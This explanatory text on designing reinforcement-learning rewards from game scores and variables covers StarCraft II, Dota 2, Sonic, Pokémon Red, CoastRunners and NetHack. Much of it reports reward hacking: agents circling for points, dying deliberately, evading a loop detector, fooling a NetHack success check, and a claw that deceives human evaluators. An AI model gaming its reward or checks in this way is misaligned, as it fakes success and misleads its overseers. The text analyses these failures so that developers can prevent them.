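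## Rewards from wins, progress and other game variables

A running game stores other variables besides the score. A strategy game records who won, and a platform game stores the hero's position. A role-playing game stores the player's items, the current level and a set of story flags, which are yes-or-no variables that switch on when the player has met a character or delivered a parcel. A host that can read these variables can compute a reward from them, even if the game has no score or a poor one. But the developer then has to decide what to reward, whereas a score already reflects the game designer's decision.

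The reward that matches the goal most exactly is often hard to learn from. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as a victory, while a dense reward gives feedback at many steps. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with four exits each, and any wrong exit ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random reaches the end once in $4^{10}$ attempts, or about once in a million. If only the end of the maze earns a reward, nearly every attempt earns 0, and the rewards don't show which attempts were better. With a reward for each junction passed, one attempt in four earns something. But the developer has then also specified a route, and an agent that found a shortcut around six of the junctions would earn less for taking it.

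### Match outcome or built-in score in StarCraft II

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players mine resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained some agents on the outcome of the match, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. They trained others on changes in the game's score, which adds up a player's current resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Human players see this score only after the match, but the environment supplies it at every step.

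No agent, whether trained on outcomes or on the score, won a game against the easiest built-in opponent. The best agent trained on outcomes learned to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of range, so the opponent often couldn't win within the 30-minute limit and the match ended in a tie. Most agents trained on the score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. This is partly because mining raises the score, but spending minerals on another worker doesn't, since the score counts both minerals and workers. The agent therefore gets no immediate reward for an investment that would increase its income later.

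*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports better results with a hierarchical agent, in which one part chooses a general strategy and others carry it out. Against weak built-in opponents, a reward for winning worked about as well as a handcrafted one. Against a stronger opponent, the reward for winning did relatively poorly, probably because the agent won too rarely to learn from its victories. The game's built-in score did not always rise with the win rate, because an agent focused on raising the score could miss its best chance to attack.

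A developer can also cut a long game into short tasks with their own rewards. Vinyals and colleagues made seven such mini-games. In one, the agent earns 10 points for each enemy roach it kills and loses 1 for each of its marines that dies. Their best agent averaged 101 points there, more than a novice human's 41 but less than half of a professional's 215. In a mini-game about producing marines, which requires several economic steps in the right order, the best agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 6. The best of many untrained networks with random weights averaged 8, and the novice averaged 138.

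### Building a progress measure and a success check

Most tasks have intermediate stages that a host can count. Let $q_t$ be a number computed from the game state at step *t*, $b$ its value at the start and $\tau$ the target, with $\tau > b$. A progress measure that keeps the best result so far is

$$P_t = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\max_{k \le t} q_k - b}{\tau - b}\right)$$

where the clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A success check is a function $C(s)$ that equals 1 if the game state *s* meets all the task's conditions and 0 otherwise.

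Suppose a robot in an invented game has to load five crates onto a ship and then launch it. The host can read the number of crates on board, $c$, and a flag $l$ that changes from 0 to 1 at launch. The developer can define $q = c + l$, with $b = 0$ and $\tau = 6$, and set $C = 1$ only if $c = 5$ and $l = 1$. One run might go like this:

| Moment | Crates on board | Launched | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
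| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three crates loaded | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One crate falls overboard | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All five crates loaded | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Ship launched | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $q$ counted only crates, a robot that never launched the ship could reach a progress of 1 and still fail. If the robot launches with three crates on board, its progress is 4/6, and the success check still returns 0. The starting value $b$ matters when episodes begin from different saved positions. If two crates are already on board, $b$ is 2, and loading a third brings progress to 1/4.

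The host can use the change in progress as a dense reward, so each new crate earns 1/6 here. The rewards add up to at most 1 in every task, which avoids most of the problems caused by raw scores of different sizes. Unloading a crate and loading it again earns nothing, because $P_t$ is based on the highest count so far. If every increase in $c$ earned a reward, the robot could earn 1/6 from the same crate any number of times.

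The measure doesn't show how hard each stage is. Launching the ship might take one key press while the fifth crate lies behind a locked door, yet both count for 1/6. Because $P_t$ never falls, the robot also loses no reward when a crate drops overboard. A separate reward for passing the success check would give the robot a stronger reason to get the crate back.

### GameWorld's 170 tasks

Ouyang and colleagues use the same kind of measure in GameWorld, which averages five tasks for each of its 34 games. Each task has a written instruction, a starting state, a target, and the variable or sum of variables that counts towards the target. Code inserted into the game's page passes those variables to the evaluator, which computes progress and success after every action.

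Each run allows 100 actions. If the agent loses all its lives, the game resets and play continues with the remaining actions, while the evaluator keeps the best progress so far. An agent that reaches 60 per cent, dies and then reaches only 30 per cent still scores 60. This suits a benchmark, because one early mistake doesn't erase an otherwise good run, but the score doesn't show how often the agent died.

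Progress and success rates can differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest progress in the original tests, at 41.9 per cent, but completed only 21.2 per cent of the tasks. Average progress of 50 per cent could mean that a model gets halfway through every task, or that it completes half of them and makes no progress in the others, so readers also need the success rate. When four agents each ran the whole benchmark ten times, each agent's progress had a standard deviation of between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models may be noise.

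The human results are less certain. The novice's 64.1 per cent comes from one postgraduate student, and a second student, who had studied the rules and practised the controls, averaged 82.6 per cent. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the novice's result using Han and colleagues' software for reviewing earlier frames.

### Weighted game variables in Dota 2

In longer games, developers often combine many variables into one reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes of a team and beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base. These are some of the rewards:

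| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero who makes the kill |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which are also rewarded, and the −0.6 for the kill itself reduces the total. The weights therefore make sense only in combination.

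The training program also subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, because anything that helps one team hurts the other. It then multiplies every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a match, so without this factor the large rewards of the final minutes would dominate training. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5.

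The third rule shares rewards among teammates. If hero *i* earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where $\tau$ here stands for "team spirit". If one hero earns 1 and the others earn 0, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. Low values help early in training, when each hero has to learn basic skills from the results of its own actions. At a value of 1, all five heroes share everything equally.

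Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. They were surprised that it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more experience than an agent trained with the full reward. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the program and 254 for the version that beat the champions.

The sparse reward also required a much longer planning horizon, one hour instead of three minutes. A win 45 minutes away is discounted to about three ten-millionths of its value with a three-minute horizon, but keeps almost half with a one-hour horizon. A dense reward lets an agent learn from nearby events without looking that far ahead, but the agent will then pursue whatever that reward measures.

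### Moving right in Sonic

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) bases reward on the character's horizontal position in its benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. It scales the reward so that travelling from the start of any level to its end earns 9,000 in total. Finishing also earns a bonus that starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero over five minutes, so a finish after three minutes adds 400. The benchmark leaves out some levels because they don't fit this reward.

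Rewarding distance works well as long as the route leads right. In Labyrinth Zone, the player has to go back left and then make up the lost ground, which takes an average human 20 to 30 seconds. A reward equal to the change in horizontal position is negative for every step to the left. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents only for passing the farthest point reached so far in the episode, which improved the results considerably.

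This change removes the penalty for going left, but the agent still has to learn when to do so. At 15 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that follows a detour of 20 to 30 seconds keeps only 1 to 5 per cent of its value.

PPO, a standard training algorithm, averaged 1,489 on the test levels when it learned each one from scratch, and 3,128 after practice on the training levels. Humans averaged 7,438. A simple program that did not use the picture and repeated its most rewarding button sequences averaged 1,904, more than PPO scored without practice. OpenAI also showed an agent that had learned to slip through walls to get farther right.

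### Events and exploration in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, has neither a score nor a direction in which the player should always walk. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, skipping the opening errands. An agent received 2 for every event, such as winning a trainer battle or advancing a quest, and 0.005 for every map position it had not yet visited in the episode. Each level gained by its Pokémon was worth 0.5 until their levels added up to 22, and an eighth of a point after that, to discourage endless fights with weak opponents. Restoring health also earned a reward:

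$$R_{\text{heal}} = 2.5\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{HP}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{HP}_i^{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{HP}_i^{\max}}$$

Here $\mathrm{HP}_i$ is the health of the *i*th Pokémon in the party.

The standard agent beat the first gym leader and reached the next area, Mt. Moon, in 97 per cent of runs. It beat the second gym leader in only 27 per cent, though players can continue without doing so.

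The size of the exploration reward strongly affected the agents' progress. Without it, they reached none of the milestones. Making it ten times larger reduced the relative value of an event from 400 new positions to 40, and the agents then rarely beat the first gym leader and avoided even battles and menus to visit more of the map.

Pleines and colleagues attribute a different failure to exploitation of the healing reward. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur passed the first milestone in 94 per cent of runs but never reached the second, Cerulean City. The reward formula applies only when health rises, so damage is not penalised. An agent earns 2.0, as much as for a story event, each time its Pokémon loses 80 per cent of its health and recovers it.

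*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports a similar loop in the opening minutes of the same game. The reward was about 1 point for a step onto a new tile, 10 for a new map and up to 50 for winning the first battle. In early experiments, agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating button patterns, and the share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. Their definition of a loop uses much the same visit counts and pattern detector as the penalties, so part of this drop may only show that the agents learned to avoid the detector.

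They also split the opening into three tasks and trained on each from its own saved position. The agents left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the tall grass in about 60 per cent and won about half of the first battles. Training had collapsed when the penalties were ten times as large.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In both Pokémon loops, the agent gets a reward for moving forward but doesn't lose it for moving back. Potential-based shaping closes this gap. The developer keeps a reward that states the goal, chooses a function $\Phi$ that estimates how promising each game state is, and adds

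$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*. (In this section *s* stands for the whole game state, not the score.) Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that rewards can guide an agent in this way without changing which policy is best, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

The proof uses the same cancellation as differencing. The return from step *t* with the extra rewards is

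$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1}\gamma^i\big(r_{t+i} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+i+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+i})\big) = G_t + \gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)$$

because the intermediate potentials cancel. Thanks to the factor $\gamma$ in $F$, they do so even with discounting, unlike the scores in plain differencing. If the host sets $\Phi(s_T)$ to 0 at the end of every episode, the new return is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. The amount subtracted depends only on the state in which the agent starts, and nothing it does afterwards can change it. All policies lose the same amount from that state, so their order stays the same and the best one remains the best. In a game that never ends, the last potential fades to nothing if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ stays within fixed limits.

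This holds even if the policy can't see $\Phi$, because every episode's return still changes by an amount fixed at the start. The host can therefore compute $\Phi$ from hidden variables while the policy plays from the screen.

A game's score can serve as $\Phi$. For example, a racing game might award points for hitting targets beside the track, and the developer might give a reward of 1 for finishing. One agent finishes with 200 points, while another circles near the targets until the time limit and collects 900. The table compares their total undiscounted rewards, with 100 points counted as 1.

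| Reward | Finishes with 200 points | Circles and collects 900 points |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing only | 1 | 0 |
| Finishing plus change in score | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Finishing, with the score used only as Φ | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |

In the last row, both agents receive rewards as they hit targets and lose them when the episode ends, so circling adds nothing to an agent's total reward, however many points it scores. This also holds with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent with 100 points loses 0.01 at every step while it holds them, and these losses and the final one exactly cancel its gains. The host must also set $\Phi$ to 0 at the time limit. If it does so only after a finish, the circling agent keeps the 9 it gained.

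The agent also needs some reward besides $\Phi$. If the score is the only signal and the developer uses it only as a potential, every policy has the same return and the agent has nothing to optimise. Clipping the extra rewards or discarding the negative ones stops them from cancelling, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not how an agent learns it. Early in training, an agent may circle for a long time before it learns that the points don't last, or it may avoid finishing because of the deduction at the end. A bad choice of $\Phi$ can slow learning. In Sonic, using horizontal position as the potential would still penalize every step to the left, even though the detour would remain part of the best route.

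Berner and colleagues modelled their Dota 2 reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing the gold. Their health reward is closer to a potential because it counts both gains and losses. A health reward of this kind in Pokémon Red would have penalized the agent for taking damage before rewarding it for healing.

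### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by changing the numbers until training worked. A reward designed this way can suit one algorithm and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They consider a reward overfit if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings used to design it, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

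Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and the water is in another corner. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger.

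The rankings of reward functions barely agreed from one setting to another. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. The rankings at two different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. For a smaller set of 107 reward functions, correlations between the rankings from four training algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, the agent spent about 12,600 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8.

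Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Of the 22 whose results allowed a test, 15 had overfit, meaning that a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. Of all participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts of the grid. Many of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. A reward tested only on a game's first level could fail on later levels for the same reason.

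The most common cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. An agent could then stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, collecting up to 60 in reward without eating. The healing reward in Pokémon Red has the same flaw, since recovering health is good but an agent that can repeat it can keep collecting the reward.

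These results come from one small grid, where every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Nearly all the participants added dense rewards anyway. The study therefore shows that people use dense rewards too readily and tune them badly, but not that a developer could omit them in a long game. The Pokémon agents failed to make progress without an exploration reward, and even in Dota 2, where agents could learn from wins alone, doing so took much more experience. The dense Dota 2 reward also needed little tuning. Berner and colleagues wrote it at the start, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They trained OpenAI Five with a single algorithm, though, so their results don't show how well the same reward weights would work with another.

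A developer who needs a dense reward can judge the trained agent with a separate, sparse success check, so that tuning the reward doesn't change the definition of success. Repeating one training run with a different discount factor or algorithm would reveal some of the reward's overfitting to the original setup. The developer can find the simplest reward errors without any training by adding up the rewards for standing still, for the shortest loop in the game and for completing the task, then comparing the three totals.

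## When a higher score is not better play

The last check on a developer's own reward, adding up the reward from the shortest loop, is just as useful for a game's built-in score. Even a carefully balanced score is designed for people, who know that the aim of a race is to finish first and who soon tire of repetition. If circling in one spot earns more points than racing, training makes circling more likely.

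### CoastRunners

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in OpenAI's Universe. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

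The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course in the normal way cannot produce as high a score, so more training would not have corrected the agent's behaviour.

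Two later accounts are unclear about where the reward came from. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points as a shaping reward given to the agent, and Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's ordinary score. This matters to anyone who extracts scores, because OpenAI used the number the game supplied rather than writing a bad reward itself.

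Whether the circling counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the training. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who uses games to test learning algorithms, since it shows that the algorithm can maximise the reward it is given. The loophole is a fault if the researcher wants a boat that races, or an agent whose racing skill carries over to other games. They also warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A score that worked well for a weak agent can therefore fail for a stronger one.

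While building Gym Retro, OpenAI also saw agents get stuck in endless loops in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance because the loops earned points quickly. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar loop in small StarCraft II battles, where researchers had written their own reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Units from the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recover over time, so the agents held back from killing them, let their shields recover and attacked again.

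### What a loop is worth

Small payments add up when they never stop. Suppose a loop pays 30 points every 100 steps and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999. The loop is then worth

$$30\left(\gamma^{100} + \gamma^{200} + \gamma^{300} + \dots\right) = \frac{30\,\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma^{100}} \approx 285$$

points. If the agent could finish the race immediately and end the episode, the finish would have to pay more than 285 points to be the better choice. Discounting also shrinks the value of a finish line that is some distance away, so a distant finish needs a larger bonus. The table gives the smallest bonus that beats the loop, assuming there are no other points on the way.

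| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Bonus needed, finish 100 steps away | Bonus needed, finish 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 | 47 | 2,636 |
| 0.999 | 285 | 315 | 470 |
| 0.9999 | 2,985 | 3,015 | 3,138 |

Changing the discount factor therefore does not reliably fix the problem. At 0.99, the loop is almost worthless, but a finish 500 steps away is worth even less. Raising it to 0.9999 lets the agent plan as far as the finish, but also makes the loop worth ten times as much as at 0.999.

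In this example, the best policy either heads for the finish at once or never does. If the agent goes round the loop *k* times and then heads for the finish, its return is a weighted average of the loop's value and the finish's value, with a weight of $\gamma^{100k}$ on the finish. That average can't exceed the larger of the two values. If the bonus is even slightly too small, the best policy therefore never finishes.

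A time limit changes this. Suppose there is no discounting, an episode lasts at most 10,000 steps, the finish is 500 steps from the loop and the agent can tell how much time is left. Its best plan is to circle 95 times, collect 2,850 points and finish just in time. A larger bonus doesn't change this plan, because the agent gets the bonus anyway. To make circling a losing choice, the bonus has to shrink by more than the 30 points the agent earns in each 100-step lap. The finishing bonus in the Sonic benchmark falls steadily to zero, but a developer still has to compare its rate of decline with the rate at which the richest loop in the game earns points.

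In these examples, finishing stops the agent from scoring more points. Dying can raise the score if the game then sends the player back to points that the agent already knows how to collect. Imagine a platform game with five lives. The first level holds 1,000 points, and all of them return if the player dies before the exit. The agent can clear this level reliably but scores only about 200 points per life on the second. If it plays as intended, it scores 1,000 points on the first level and 200 with each of its five lives on the second, for a total of about 2,000. If it deliberately dies just before the first exit every time, it scores 5,000.

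Going on to the second level would earn a higher score only if the agent averaged more than 800 points per life there, which it can't do without practice. Ending the episode at the first death removes the reason to die, but the Farama Foundation discourages this change for Atari games. Starting some episodes on the second level would leave the rules unchanged and give the agent the practice it needs.

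### Paying for each gain only once

The most direct remedy for a loop is to stop rewarding the same thing twice. In CoastRunners, the host could reward each target once per race, but it would need to track which targets the boat has hit, and it can't get that from the score. The score increases by the same amount whether the boat hits a new target or repeats an old one. Rewarding only new high scores helps when digits flicker, but it doesn't help here because the score never falls, so every added point sets a new high.

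With access to the game state, the host can prevent repeated rewards. For the StarCraft battles, it could record the lowest total of health and shields that each enemy has reached and give a reward only when an attack brings the total below that. Agents would then earn nothing for removing shields that an enemy had regained. In a race, though, an agent rewarded only once for each target would have no reason to finish after hitting them all, so finishing must also earn a reward.

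If only new progress earns a reward, the designer must decide what counts as new. Dharna and colleagues recount an early experiment by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever a screen had no close match among them. The agent soon left its starting room, as he had hoped. But it then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and walking people kept combining into screens that the program counted as new.

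Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens. This worked because the animations changed the picture less than a new area did. In a game with large moving backgrounds, the same threshold might reward the animation or miss a new area. Pleines and colleagues later counted map positions in the same game instead. An agent then earns no exploration reward for standing still and watching flowers, but this method again requires access to the game state.

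### Learning the goal from people

Two of the remedies OpenAI proposed for CoastRunners use what human players know. An agent could imitate recorded human play, and it would then try to complete the course because the vast majority of people would. People could also judge the quality of the agent's episodes. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the agent from circling.

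Imitation keeps the agent racing only while the developer relies on it. An agent that starts reinforcement learning after learning to race from demonstrations may never find the lagoon. But if the reward is still the unmodified score, staying in the lagoon scores higher than racing, and the training algorithm will favour it if the agent ever gets there.

Human feedback can replace the score, but people can misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 method in which a person watches two video clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The program infers a reward from these choices. A simulated robot trained this way to grasp an object learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge corrected this particular fault.

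In a boat race, people judging a clip of a few seconds may see a boat hit three targets and think it is racing skilfully. Only a longer clip would show it returning to the same targets. Judging whole episodes avoids this problem but takes more of each person's time.

OpenAI also suggested learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, most of which would show that finishing matters. It pointed out that such a reward could mislead an agent in a new setting. For example, if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent might treat it as unimportant where it is dangerous.

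### Score and ascension in NetHack

In a racing game, a developer can at least reward the agent for finishing. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is so long that an agent would almost never receive a reward for winning. To win, or "ascend", a player has to descend through more than 50 levels, which the program generates anew for each game, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape from the dungeon and pass through five very hard final levels to offer the amulet to a god.

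In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) adapted NetHack for reinforcement learning and recommended comparing agents by score for the time being. The score depends on, among other things, how deep the player has gone, how many enemies they have killed, how much gold they have collected and what they have learned about potions, scrolls and wands. Küttler and colleagues called the score a sensible proxy for incremental progress but thought that maximising it would probably not be enough to win. They also noted that expert players can win the game, or "ascend", while keeping their score as low as possible.

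An agent can outscore its competitors without coming close to winning the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition that ranked agents first by number of ascensions, or wins, and then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so the score decided the result. The top agent's median score was 5,300. The lowest score possible for a win is 12,200, and the average in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million.

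The winning program passed that minimum fairly often with a strong character. As a Valkyrie, it scored more than 30,000 points in one game in twenty. Its better Valkyries also reached the tenth dungeon level, though usually not in the games with such high scores, and they were still far from the amulet. A player can therefore score 30,000 by winning or after seeing only a fraction of the dungeon.

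Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the competition learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. The competition report suggests that the rules contributed to this behaviour. The organisers assigned characters in rotation and ranked entries by the median, so a team gained most by keeping its weak characters alive. Some agents stayed near the top of the dungeon for this reason, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

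Not all of this behaviour was learned. People wrote the three best entries by hand, with explicit strategies for fighting, eating and exploring. Their programmers knew that the aim was to ascend, but they were competing on median score, and knowing the goal does not protect a player who cannot ignore a misleading score.

According to *LuckyMera* (2023), a program called BotHack had already ascended in an older version of the game, but it relied mostly on an exploit that the current version no longer allows.

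*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) also tested learning from demonstrations. It extended the winning program to record which strategy it was using, and trained neural networks on the games the program played. The best network improved on the median score of earlier purely neural agents by 127 per cent when it learned only from recordings, and by 25 per cent in the comparison that allowed practice in the game. But enlarging the networks and the dataset was not enough to match the best hand-written programs. The program that supplied the demonstrations never ascended, so even a perfect copy of it would not be expected to win the game.

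Replacing the score with a milestone can also fail, because the check for the milestone may accept something else. One NetHack task asks the agent to reach the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent achieved an unprecedented 40 per cent success rate while staying on the first level. It ate a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters took on random appearances. When one looked like the Oracle, the success check accepted it.

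Researchers still report NetHack scores for language models that play without any special training. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) adds a separate measure of progress through the game. GPT-5 averaged 1,279 points and 4.64 per cent progress when it could call ready-made skills written in code, and 233 points and 1.78 per cent when it had to choose the game's basic actions one by one. With the skills, its score was more than five times as high, but its progress was only about 2.6 times as high.

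In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six models play 410 games each. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after every ten games each model could revise its notes and software tools. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 points in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five. The other five models averaged less than 2,000 in both periods, and two of them scored lower in the second.

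In an early game, Opus 5.5 dug down to the eleventh level with a beginner's character, died there and scored 576. In a later game, it scored 25,822. The model's first big jump in average score came mainly from three games in which it followed its own rule for playing without a digging tool, which was to kill monsters and gain experience before going deeper. The early game's low score seems reasonable, and a reward based on depth alone would also have been misleading there, because a beginner has little chance of surviving on the eleventh level.

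These results do not show that agents in 2026 are closer to ascending than the best program of 2021. Singh and colleagues used only Valkyries and gave the models an expert guide, but the competition's winner had to play every type of character. Their games also stopped after 50,000 actions. A typical successful game can last for hundreds of thousands of turns, so an ordinary win was unlikely within that limit. An average of 6,000 points is less than a thousandth of what people score when they ascend.

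### When no policy can game a proxy

A score used in place of a goal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when improving a proxy can never make things worse. Let $J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward that captures the goal exactly, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

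$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In CoastRunners, $\pi$ could be a policy that finishes the race and $\pi'$ one that circles without finishing. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

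The main theorem leaves very little room for safe proxies. If an agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same return. In the second case, it teaches the agent nothing. (Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking intact.)

The requirement is stricter than it sounds, because a proxy can rank every ordinary policy correctly and still fail. Here is an invented race.

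| Policy | Value for the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the first checkpoint | 1 | 300 |
| Finish | 4 | 400 |
| Toss a coin, then either crash or finish | 2 | 200 |

The score ranks the first three policies correctly. But the coin toss serves the goal better than stopping at the checkpoint (2 against 1) and scores lower (200 against 300). To prevent this, the scores would need the same proportions as the values, such as 0, 100 and 400. Game designers have no reason to space points so exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that choose each action from the current state alone, even when limited to those that come close to the best possible return or act almost without randomness.

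The theorem no longer applies if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. In that case, there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies as the goal does. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If it can only decide which rooms to clean, rewarding it for two of them is safe, but rewarding it for just one is not, because cleaning that room alone would earn more than cleaning the other two. The proof guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think that a particular game's score is one.

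Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts any reversal between two policies, even if no training run would ever produce them. In the example, a driver who tosses a coin before the race would make the score hackable, but nobody would worry about an agent learning to do that. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

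Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It starts with a reference policy, such as imitation of human players, and considers only proxies that correlate with the goal under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if

$$J_{\text{goal}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

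where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that maximises the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. In the invented race, the best policy for the score is to finish, so the score passes this test. The score in CoastRunners would fail it, provided that people who finish the course also tend to score more than people who don't. A boat that circles for ever never finishes, while an imitator of human players usually would.

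### Games in which score and skill agree

Many scores make good training signals, even though the theory explains why no score is safe in general. OpenAI found that agents did well on Gradius, among other games. A Gradius player has to keep dodging enemies to go on scoring, so a higher score usually requires better play. The 395 scores that Qiu and colleagues extracted also led to some improvement on games outside the training set, which would be surprising if most of those scores had rewarded pointless loops.

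A score with repeatable points can still measure good play if the points get harder to earn. Snake offers an endless supply of apples, all worth the same, but each one makes the snake longer and the next apple harder to reach, so an agent can keep scoring only by playing better. Laps of the lagoon don't get harder, so an agent can keep scoring there without improving.

| Game | Do repeated points get harder to earn? | What stops the income? |
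|---|---|---|
| Snake | Yes, because the body grows | Crashing |
| Gradius | Yes, because later enemies are harder to survive | Losing the last ship |
| CoastRunners | No, the three targets keep returning | Finishing the race |
| StarCraft battles against Protoss | No, the shields keep recovering | Killing the enemy |
| NetHack | Only partly, if the agent stays on early levels | Dying |

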